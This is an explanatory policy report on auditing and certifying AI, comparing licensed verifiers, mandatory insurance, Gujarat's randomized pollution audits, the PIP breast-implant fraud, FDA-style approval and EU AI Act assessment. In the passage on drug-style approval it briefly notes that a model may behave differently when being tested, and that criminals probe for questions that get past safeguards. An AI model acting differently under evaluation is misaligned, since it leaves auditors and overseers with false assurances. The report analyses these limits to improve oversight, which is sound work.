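These exceptions are the main sanction after a failed audit. An IVO that finds a fault in a certified model can require a correction and suspend the certificate until the developer makes it. The developer can refuse to make the correction, give up the certificate and keep selling the model. IVOs must also have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new use. But the Act does not specify how large a change must be to count as material, so two IVOs could treat the same update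 differently.

The IVOs must share data with the department and report to it every year. The Commissioner of Consumer Protection can suspend or remove an IVO that breaks the rules, is not independent, or uses an ineffective or misleading process. The commissioner can also act when the public interest requires it, or when a certified model causes a harm that the IVO was supposed to guard against and the harm reveals a serious deficiency in the IVO's methods. Section 47 does not say what happens to the certificates of an IVO that loses its approval. A developer that did nothing wrong might be left with a worthless certificate, or one that misleads a jury.

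The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it begins. In that time the department has to approve the IVOs, and the IVOs have to recruit developers and test their models. A lawsuit in which a certificate matters could only come after a model is certified. The evaluation will probably show how many companies joined and what the audits involved, but not whether certified models did less harm.

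### Whether verifiers would compete on leniency

LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them. A strict IVO may lose clients to a lenient one, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee called a potential "race to the bottom". The experiment in Gujarat gives that concern some support, since pollution auditors there reported more truthfully once factories no longer chose and paid them. California's ban on fees that depend on the result helps only a little, because an IVO that fails a client may still lose next year's contract.

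Supporters reply that the state can revoke the licence of a lenient IVO. How much this deters an IVO depends on how likely it is to be caught and how much future business it would lose. Suppose, using invented figures, that a strict IVO earns $3.5 million a year and could earn $5 million by being lenient. A year of leniency gains it $1.5 million, while losing its licence costs it $3.5 million for each remaining year. With two years remaining after the current one, leniency is profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above about 21%. With one year remaining, the threshold is about 43%, and in the final year the IVO has no future income from the pilot to lose. The threat of revocation weakens in this way near the end of any fixed-term pilot, unless IVOs expect the state to extend it. The state may also hesitate to remove one of only five approved bodies while developers are relying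 on its certificates.

Another reply is that the government can audit outcomes. It doesn't need to understand an IVO's tests if it can see that the models the IVO certified do more harm than others. This could work for frequent harms, such as leaks of personal data or dangerous medical advice, if the state collects its own figures instead of relying on the IVOs' reports. It would not work for rare disasters. Suppose a lenient IVO certified ten models, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. There would still be about a 70% chance that none of them did so during the three and a half years of Connecticut's pilot, and the IVO's record would look perfect.

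The size of the legal benefit matters more than either reply suggests. Under California's 2025 bill, a certificate from the most lenient approved body would have given the same immunity as one from the strictest, so developers had reason to look for the easiest audit. In Connecticut, a certificate is only evidence, which a court is free to ignore, and an injured person's lawyer can argue that the IVO's tests were poor. A developer that expects to be sued therefore has some reason to pay for a rigorous audit. But the smaller benefit also makes certificates less attractive, and a developer may decide that one isn't worth the cost of the audit and the risk of a bad result.

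### Requiring insurance instead

LawAI would replace licensed verifiers with a law requiring frontier developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance. Insurers would examine each developer, charge more for riskier models and offer discounts for better safeguards. An IVO collects its fee even if it passes a dangerous model, whereas an insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay claims from its own capital. If the law made cover a condition of operating, private insurers would have something close to a veto, because a developer that none of them would accept could not operate.

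The argument depends on liability law. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on a California policy report, argues that liability grows automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of safeguards to the companies, which often know best how to reduce risk cheaply. Insurance can also correct for harms that a company would otherwise ignore. A LawAI blog post by someone who works for an AI insurer compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, while an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house.

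Many insurers would rather avoid covering AI than price it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their cover for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still never built a system for verifying their customers' security. CSIS therefore also supports licensed IVOs. If insurers need someone to inspect the models, mandatory insurance would still depend on good audits, though insurers would now be relying on them.

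Insurance works least well for the largest losses. Suppose a developer holds $1 billion of cover, and its model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $1 million, because it never pays more than the limit, so the premium would reflect about 1% of the expected damage. The developer's own assets might cover some of the rest, but it would go bankrupt once they ran out. Raising the limit to $100 billion would solve this only if an insurer were willing to sell the policy. One flaw in a widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once, so an insurer cannot count on some customers' premiums to pay for other customers' losses.

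Trout (2024) proposes that the government itself insure against AI disasters. Developers of models above a computing threshold would have to join the programme and pay a fee that reflects their risk. The government could use the fee to reward safer behaviour. Officials would still have to estimate each model's risk credibly, which is the same problem that insurers and IVOs face. Trout also concedes that the financial case for the programme fails for risks to human survival, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

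### Developers that never apply

An optional certificate has no direct effect on a developer that does not want one. Connecticut's legal benefit appeals most to companies with money to lose in American courts and a good chance of passing. A small company with few assets, or a foreign one that a Connecticut court can't easily reach, has less to gain. A developer that suspects its model would fail has a reason to avoid an audit, which could produce a record of dangers it had ignored.

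In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 50 were dangerous, and the audit caught 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly failed 10% of the safe ones. Now suppose audits are optional and developers submit half of the safe models but only a fifth of the dangerous ones.

| | Models | Dangerous models | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | about 430 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Submitted but failed | about 56 | 8 | 14% |
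| Never submitted | 515 | 40 | 8% |

A careful buyer would learn a lot from the certificate, because a model without one is about 18 times as likely to be dangerous. But all 48 dangerous models without certificates can stay on sale, including 40 that no IVO has examined. California's law also doesn't make a developer liable solely for failing to comply with one of its standards.

Customers could give developers a reason to seek certification even when the law does not require it. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Miles Brundage, whose institute receives funding from Fathom, suggests that large companies buying AI models may demand audits, and that insurers and investors could do the same. A hospital or a bank could refuse to use an uncertified model, and a state could require certification in its contracts. This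 would put pressure on developers that sell to large organisations, but not on a company that releases a model free of charge or on criminals who choose a model because it has few safeguards.

In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of models above a computing threshold and for the power to block or reverse the release of those that fail. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, as in Hadfield's original version. Those developers could no longer opt out, but they could still look for the most lenient IVO unless the government assigned them one.

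## Who chooses and pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

Illinois's auditors and the licensed verifiers in California and Connecticut will typically work for the companies they examine. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested what happens when auditors don't work for the companies they examine. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and compared auditors' reports with independent measurements at the same factories.

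### The old system

Gujarat has had compulsory pollution audits since 1996, when its High Court ordered them after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. Every year, each plant with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a certified audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent their report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

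The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But a plant could still choose a more lenient firm. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although the researchers estimated that doing one properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

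The board considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board ignored them. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), the court refused in 2010 and ordered the board to act on the reports.

### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to new rules and 240 stayed under the old ones.

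Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits, which the researchers called "backchecks", to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew how likely a visit was but not which plants the colleges would choose.

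In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

### How the backchecks exposed false reports

Auditors and backcheckers measured the same pollutants at the same points and by the same methods. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered backchecks at plants still under the old rules, without telling the auditors or passing the results to the board.

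The legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit and only 7% exceeded it. The backchecks found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. If plants had been running their equipment just well enough to comply, the backcheck readings would have clustered below the limit too.

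| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Share of all violations that auditors missed or hid | about 65% | about 14% |

The last row is calculated from the study's averages and assumes that auditors never falsely reported a violation. A regulator that used the old reports to decide which plants to close would have missed about two-thirds of the violations.

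Some of the gap between audits and backchecks could have arisen even if the auditors were honest, because plants knew when they were coming and could have run their filters that day. But plants under the new rules also knew, and the gap there was much smaller. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the new rules did not simply attract more honest firms.

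### Why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the average effect, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the highest 1% of readings are capped.

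The share of readings within the legal limit was 57% under the old rules and about 3 percentage points higher under the new ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, often without getting below the limit.

This matches how the board punished violations. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. An honest audit was therefore a threat mainly to plants far above the limit, which could lose their electricity. The experiment did not vary the penalties, so the evidence that fear of punishment drove the cleanup is that the plants most likely to be punished were the ones that cleaned up.

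About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, and the new rules did not significantly change that share. Among plants that did file, the fall in emissions was smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers think especially dirty plants under the old rules avoided filing, which would make the remaining plants in that group look cleaner. Randomly assigning auditors cannot help if a company avoids the audit altogether, as many employers in New York may have done.

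The board could also check repairs before lifting a closure order. *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes one plant that the board ordered to close in January 2009. The plant installed pollution equipment 16 days later, and inspectors visited twice within the next week. In May the board ordered the plant to close again, apparently because the equipment had not solved the problem. The plant then changed its production process, and the board lifted the order in June after another inspection.

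### Which part of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, fixed pay and backchecks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they argue that some would not work alone. Without backchecks, auditors could keep the higher fee and still invent readings. If plants could choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still get business, even with some backchecks. An auditor assigned at random cannot audit properly for a fee that doesn't cover the measurements.

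The evidence for pay for accuracy, which came a year later, is weaker. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling during the first year, but when the bonuses began it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed then could have caused the jump.

A reform in Italy suggests that random assignment can help even without the rest of the package. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) studied what happened when local politicians could no longer choose the auditors of their municipalities' accounts and auditors were instead assigned at random. Municipal surpluses and debt repayments improved, most where auditors had been at greatest risk of capture by the politicians. The improvement was also larger where auditors had more expertise, so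 an independent auditor who does not understand the accounts may achieve little.

### More inspections without better-targeted penalties

The researchers also tested whether the board could reduce pollution by inspecting plants more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 960 plants, including those in the audit study. The researchers roughly doubled inspections at half of the plants, chosen at random. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which plants were in which group.

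Compliance rose only slightly. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* explains that the extra visits found many more plants slightly over the limit but no more at five or ten times the limit, because the board was already visiting the worst offenders often. Some plants just over the limit moved just below it. Most of the others had little reason to change, since the board rarely punished moderate violations however often it found them.

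When the board chose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest sometimes ten times. Using a model, the researchers estimate that these targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The two experiments therefore support choosing auditors at random but concentrating inspections on the companies most likely to be dangerous.

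The researchers recommend penalties that are milder but more certain, such as a tax on emissions or a market in emission permits. Gujarat later tried such a market in Surat, using devices that measure emissions continuously. According to J-PAL, participating plants cut their emissions by 20 to 30% compared with plants under the ordinary rules.

### What Gujarat kept

In 2015 the board adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state, and plants began paying for the audits. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the board had not introduced on-site backchecks by 2019. Officials reviewed the audit reports instead, so they had no independent measurements to help them detect invented readings. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but made no changes.

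India introduced national rules for environmental audits in 2025. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* says the rules provide for random assignment of auditors. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to ‘supplement’ monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may also hire auditors themselves and that the rules leave payment to later guidelines. Nearly half of the posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant, so even accurate reports may lead to little enforcement.

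### Applying the results to AI

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites the Gujarat experiment in its case for independent AI audits. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends letting general-purpose models be tested before full release by auditors the developer did not select. Random assignment and a fixed fee should suit AI audits, because an auditor has less reason to please a developer that cannot hire or fire it.

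But more honest reports might not make developers act. Gujarat's board could shut a plant, whereas an adverse audit in Illinois can lead at most to a fine.

An AI auditor might have only half a dozen frontier developers as possible clients, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. The auditor might also hope to sell one of those developers other services. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that selling other services can create a conflict of interest even when a public body appoints the auditor. It adds that appointment may cause delays and that private auditors may get less access than a public authority would.

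Many qualified people also own shares in the developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Excluding everyone with a stake could leave too few auditors. If only two suitable firms remained, a random draw would still prevent the developer from choosing its auditor, but the developer could more easily court both firms in advance.

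Drawing a new auditor every year would also waste time. The Gujarat researchers suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn how a client works, as in financial auditing. A deep audit of a frontier developer can take months, so an authority might assign one auditor for three years and then draw another. By the third year, the auditor would know the company better but might have grown too close to its staff.

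Backchecks are harder to transfer to AI audits. Two competent teams measuring particulates with the same equipment should get similar numbers, which can be compared with a legal limit. There is no agreed way to measure how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the result depends on how skilfully the testers question the model. If a second team finds a dangerous ability that the first team reported absent, the first report was wrong, but if neither team finds it, both may have missed it. Paying auditors for agreeing with the backcheckers could encourage them to copy the backcheckers' tests instead of looking for new dangers.

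Backchecks could still catch auditors who invent or misreport results. A second team could repeat a sample of the recorded tests on the same version of the model, with the same settings and safeguards. In Gujarat, checking a sample of plants was enough because each auditor had many. If an auditor has 15 plants and each has a 20% chance of a backcheck, there is about a 96% chance that at least one will be checked. For an auditor with a single frontier developer, the chance is only 20%. But these audits would be few enough that an authority could backcheck every one.

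## Medical devices: private certifiers in Europe and a state regulator in the United States

High-risk medical devices, such as heart valves and breast implants, need approval before sale in both Europe and the United States. In Europe, the manufacturer needs a certificate from an organisation it chooses and pays, much as AI developers in California and Connecticut will choose and pay their verifiers. In the United States, the manufacturer needs permission from a federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Both systems are decades old, so there is evidence on what happens when a certifier misses a fraud, and a little evidence on which system is safer.

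### Two routes to market

The European certifiers are "notified bodies", private or public organisations that a member state designates to assess products before sale. A device that passes can carry the CE mark and be sold throughout the EU.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines a high-risk device | A notified body that the manufacturer chooses | The FDA |
| Who can cancel the permission to sell | The notified body, by suspending or withdrawing its certificate | The FDA |
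| Who can order a recall | National authorities | The FDA |

A notified body may see itself as working for the manufacturers whose devices it assesses. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email in which a private notified body described itself as "a client working on behalf of the manufacturer" and treated the clinical data as commercially sensitive.

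The FDA reviews some devices more strictly than others. The riskiest generally need Premarket Approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. Even for these devices, according to *From Registry to Reality*, only a minority of manufacturers have to run randomised, blinded trials, and the trials often measure a stand-in, such as a test result, instead of patients' health. Another route, called 510(k), requires a manufacturer to show only that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. An Institute of Medicine report called for the FDA to abandon 510(k) because that route could not assure safety and effectiveness.

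### How a fraud escaped the certifier

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold nearly a million defective breast implants worldwide between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Its notified body was the German firm TÜV Rheinland. In 1997 TÜV approved PIP's quality system, its procedures for designing, making and checking its products, and later renewed that approval three times. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also certified the design of PIP's silicone implants.

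The design specified a silicone gel made by the American company Nusil. From October 2002, PIP instead filled many implants with a cheap gel of its own. TÜV's auditors inspected PIP 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 and never discovered this. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel when they heard an audit was coming, and the company deleted its purchases of the gel's ingredients from its computer records. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that a notified body's role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products.

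But PIP left its records of Nusil purchases intact. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), noted that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that should have contained it, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors, who had checked the purchasing department, could have exposed the fraud by comparing gel purchases with implant production and then visiting without warning, or by asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

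TÜV replied that the comparison was harder than it sounds because auditors would have had to separate orders for one gel from those for many other raw materials, allow for old stock and cancelled orders, and match the result to one of several product lines. It also argued that, until late 2009, PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other manufacturers'. These points may excuse TÜV for not doing the full calculation at every visit, but a year of high production without buying any of the main ingredient should have raised questions.

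According to a related ruling that the Cour de cassation (2023) issued on the same day, auditors from TÜV's French sister company had also noticed large and repeated departures from the approved procedures for sterilising implants and handling complaints. They played these down and recommended keeping the certificate, while their firm grew steadily closer to PIP.

The French health regulator discovered the gel during an inspection in March 2010, more than seven years after the fraud began. TÜV then suspended its certificates. More than half of the 30,000 French women with PIP implants later had them removed.

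A French appeal court found that the FDA refused to authorise PIP's silicone implants in May 2000. The refusal protected American women, but it came two years before PIP changed the gel, so it doesn't show that the FDA would have caught the fraud. A company can switch products just as easily after government approval as after private certification.

An AI developer could use the same trick by having one model audited and deploying another. Inspectors could compare digital fingerprints of the two models' files if they had access to the company's servers. They could also check for undeclared models by comparing the computing time a company bought with the training runs it declared, much as TÜV could have checked the gel.

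### Who paid for the mistake

PIP went into liquidation within weeks, and many of the women sued TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany in 2008, claimed €40,000. German courts had so far rejected all such claims, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's top court what a notified body had to do.

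The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. If there was evidence that a device might not comply, however, the body had to take all the steps necessary to do its job. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients could claim compensation from them.

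This rule could reward a certifier for reading fewer records, because it would then find less evidence. The French courts reduced that danger by holding that the purchasing records available to TÜV's auditors were themselves evidence of a problem, whether or not the auditors had realised it.

The French courts took ten years to settle whether TÜV was liable. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay each claimant €3,000. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and the Cour de cassation annulled that reversal in 2018, according to a government reply in the Assemblée nationale. Two appeal courts then found TÜV liable in 2021, but for different periods. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others whose documents did not prove that they had the certified model (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce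 de Toulon*, 2021). The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) held TÜV liable only from September 2006.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation made the finding of negligence final but left the compensation unsettled. It held that the court in Aix had started the period of liability too early, in April 2001, before the fraud began. It also held that the court in Paris had started it too late, because the records already looked suspicious in 2004. It sent these questions to an appeal court in Lyon, whose judgments could also be appealed.

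Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) describes an award to 13 women that averaged €16,555 each. If all 13,456 women in the Aix case received that much, TÜV would owe about €223 million. The risk of owing that much should make a certifier more careful, though a manager who approves a lax audit may have retired before the firm has to pay. A small AI audit firm could not pay such a sum, so a law that makes auditors liable would also need to require them to carry insurance.

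French criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud and sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison. This is consistent with the civil rulings, since a certifier can be both deceived and careless. If AI auditors could escape liability whenever a developer deceived them, they would have little reason to look for deception.

### Stricter certifiers, and too few of them

In 2017 the EU replaced its directive on medical devices with a stricter regulation. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products. A company could still run a fraud like PIP's for almost five years before the first surprise visit. Governments also supervise notified bodies more closely. Before a country designates one, experts from the European Commission and other member states help assess it.

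Existing notified bodies had to apply for designation again under a higher standard, and those that qualified could not keep up with the demand for new certificates. In 2023 the EU therefore let many older devices stay on sale with certificates from the earlier, weaker system until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

The EU may now relax the rules. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* notes that a Commission proposal from December 2025 would end fixed five-year recertification. TÜV-Verband, the German certifiers' trade association, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the proposal would also largely abolish unannounced audits. Its members sell those audits, but the PIP case supports its argument. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves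 MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026.

### Are devices safer under the FDA?

*Scoping review on regulation* reports that devices approved in the EU before the United States carry a higher risk of later safety alerts and recalls. The FDA may keep out dangerous devices that notified bodies let through, or make manufacturers improve them first. But manufacturers may also take their newest designs to Europe first, and new designs may be riskier whoever approves them. Devices that went on sale earlier have also had more time to cause an alert. A fair comparison would match devices by type and novelty and count serious problems per patient per year.

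Europe's secrecy makes that difficult. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* describes a study of British safety alerts in which researchers asked manufacturers for basic information about 192 withdrawn or recalled devices, including who had approved them and on what clinical evidence. Only four manufacturers supplied it.

American approval comes later than European authorisation, and that delay counts against any safety advantage it has. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, examined 27 devices for ten heart and blood-vessel treatments. Only seven of the devices also had FDA approval, and the gap between European and American authorisation was three to seven years. European patients got both good and bad devices sooner, so the dates alone cannot show whether patients gained overall.

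The benefit of early access depends heavily on how quickly authorities withdraw the bad devices. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten new devices reach Europe four years before the United States. Eight of them each save 10 lives a year, and the other two each cause 30 deaths a year. Over the four years, the eight good devices save 320 lives. If nobody withdraws the two bad devices, they cause 240 deaths, and the net gain is 80 lives. If authorities withdraw them after one year, they cause 60 deaths, and the net gain is 260 lives. PIP's implants stayed on sale for more than seven years after the fraud began, so authorities that let products in early cannot assume that they will catch their mistakes quickly.

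### Drug-style approval for frontier AI

Some people want the US government to approve frontier models as the FDA approves drugs and high-risk devices, and bills in Congress would let the government block a model. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that such a system deserves serious consideration and points out that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Those approvals show that a regulator can assess AI with a defined medical purpose, but general-purpose models are harder to assess.

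Approval works best when the product stays the same. The pill on sale has the same composition as the pill in the trial, but a developer may change an AI model's filters, tools or training every few weeks. A regulator could partly address this by approving a range of changes in advance, as the FDA already does for some AI devices, and requiring a re-audit for any other change. It would still have to decide which changes are safe to pre-approve.

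The FDA also weighs a drug's risks against its benefits for a particular disease. Doctors accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would not accept in a headache pill. A frontier model has too many uses, from homework to biological research, for a regulator to add up all their benefits. Supporters of approval could avoid this problem by having the regulator ask a narrower question, such as whether the model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The regulator would then need to set a limit for each danger, but would not need to estimate the model's total value.

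Testing is a more serious difficulty, because a chatbot can be used far more often than a drug. If 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none suffers a certain side effect, statisticians can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. If 100,000 people later take the drug, fewer than about 100 would be affected. If 3,000 test conversations with a chatbot produce no dangerous answer, the same limit would allow up to 100,000 dangerous answers in 100 million conversations.

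Developers can narrow the gap, because an automated test conversation costs far less than a patient in a trial. Three million tests without a failure would bring the limit down to about one in a million. But the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Criminals search for the rare question that gets past a model's safeguards, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. A regulator could require teams of experts to attack the model as criminals would, but if they found no weakness, the regulator still wouldn't have a reliable error rate.

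Approval at the point of sale would also miss some dangers. A drug mostly harms people who take it, but an AI model could cause harm before its release if a thief stole it or the developer's staff misused it. Drug regulation offers a partial solution, since companies need the FDA's permission before they test a new drug on people, long before they can sell it. An AI regulator could likewise require permission before a developer trains a very large model or uses it widely inside the company. The regulator would need access to the developer's systems to enforce this.

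Delay would do more harm in AI than in medicine. Frontier developers release new models several times a year, so a wait of three to seven years would amount to a ban. Even a review of a few months could leave customers with an older model that is less capable and perhaps less safe. To finish a review in weeks, the regulator would have to compete with the companies it regulates for experts.

*Certified Safe* accepts that much of this groundwork comes first. It lists four measures that governments should seriously pursue before they require approval for frontier models, and three others it considers urgent. A critic could conclude that approval should wait until reliable tests exist. Supporters of approval could reply that companies will have less reason to develop those tests while they can sell models without them.

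The argument for requiring approval before release is strongest for models whose files a developer intends to publish. A hospital can return a faulty implant to its manufacturer, and a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, no authority can recall every copy, so a check before release may be the only one that could prevent harm.

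## The EU AI Act: certificates from one body, withdrawal orders from another

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI in the same way that the EU already regulates medical devices and many other products. Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale, either a notified body or the company that makes it checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. Once the system is on sale, a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products, can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, even if a notified body has certified it. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, need no certificate, but the European Commission can act to have them restricted or recalled.

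### Which rules already apply

A system can count as high-risk if it is intended for a sensitive use on the Act's list, such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring or facial recognition. It can also count if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. The Act's duties fall mainly on the "provider", the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name.

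*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems less than a week before most of them were due to start. The stated reasons were late technical standards and countries that had been slow to set up their authorities.

| Rules | In force from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as inferring employees' emotions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
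| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems on the list of uses, including hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement does not cover Articles 43 and 44, which govern assessments and certificates, so the procedure for certifying systems is in force before anyone has to use it. Article 79, which lets authorities stop a dangerous system, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*. But the high-risk requirements do not apply to hiring systems until December 2027, so authorities cannot yet find a hiring system in breach of them. Until then, they can use Article 79 against banned practices and breaches of the Act's transparency rules.

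Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay on sale unchanged for ten years. Most software companies will want to update their products sooner, but the exemption gives them a reason to put off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

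### Who assesses a system before sale

The European Commission's *Article 43*, which covers conformity assessment, makes the choice of assessor depend on the system's purpose.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as facial recognition, if the provider fully applies recognised EU standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
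| Hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure and the other listed uses | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

A provider that assesses its own system checks its quality management, technical documentation and development process against the Act. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. No outsider examines the system, so this is not an audit or a certification in the usual sense. A buyer who sees the mark on a hiring tool might easily assume that an outsider had examined it.

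Under Annex VII of the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a notified body reviews the provider's quality management and technical documents and can examine the training data. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it can run its own. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

The annex also makes it harder to shop for a lenient assessor. An applicant must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about refusals. If a body refuses a certificate because of poor training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Few other rules on AI audits specify what a developer must change before reapplying.

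As with medical devices, the provider usually chooses and pays its notified body. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) work for Germany's accreditation body, which supervises notified bodies. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, they note that scholars have criticised the reliance on private firms hired by the companies they assess. Their own criticism concerns AI in regulated products, where an AI component counts as high-risk only if the law on the product already requires an outside assessment. Legislators who were thinking of fire or electric shocks may therefore have unintentionally decided how closely anyone will examine the AI.

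Some products fall outside the procedure. Jacobs and colleagues point out that no assessment under the Act applies to AI in vehicles, which have their own safety laws. The July amendment moved machinery into the same category. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

### Certificates, changes and new assessments

The amendment did not change the rules on certificates, which are in AGORA's copy of the original Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). A certificate lasts at most four years for a system on the list of uses and five years for AI in a regulated product. The notified body can renew it for the same period after a new assessment.

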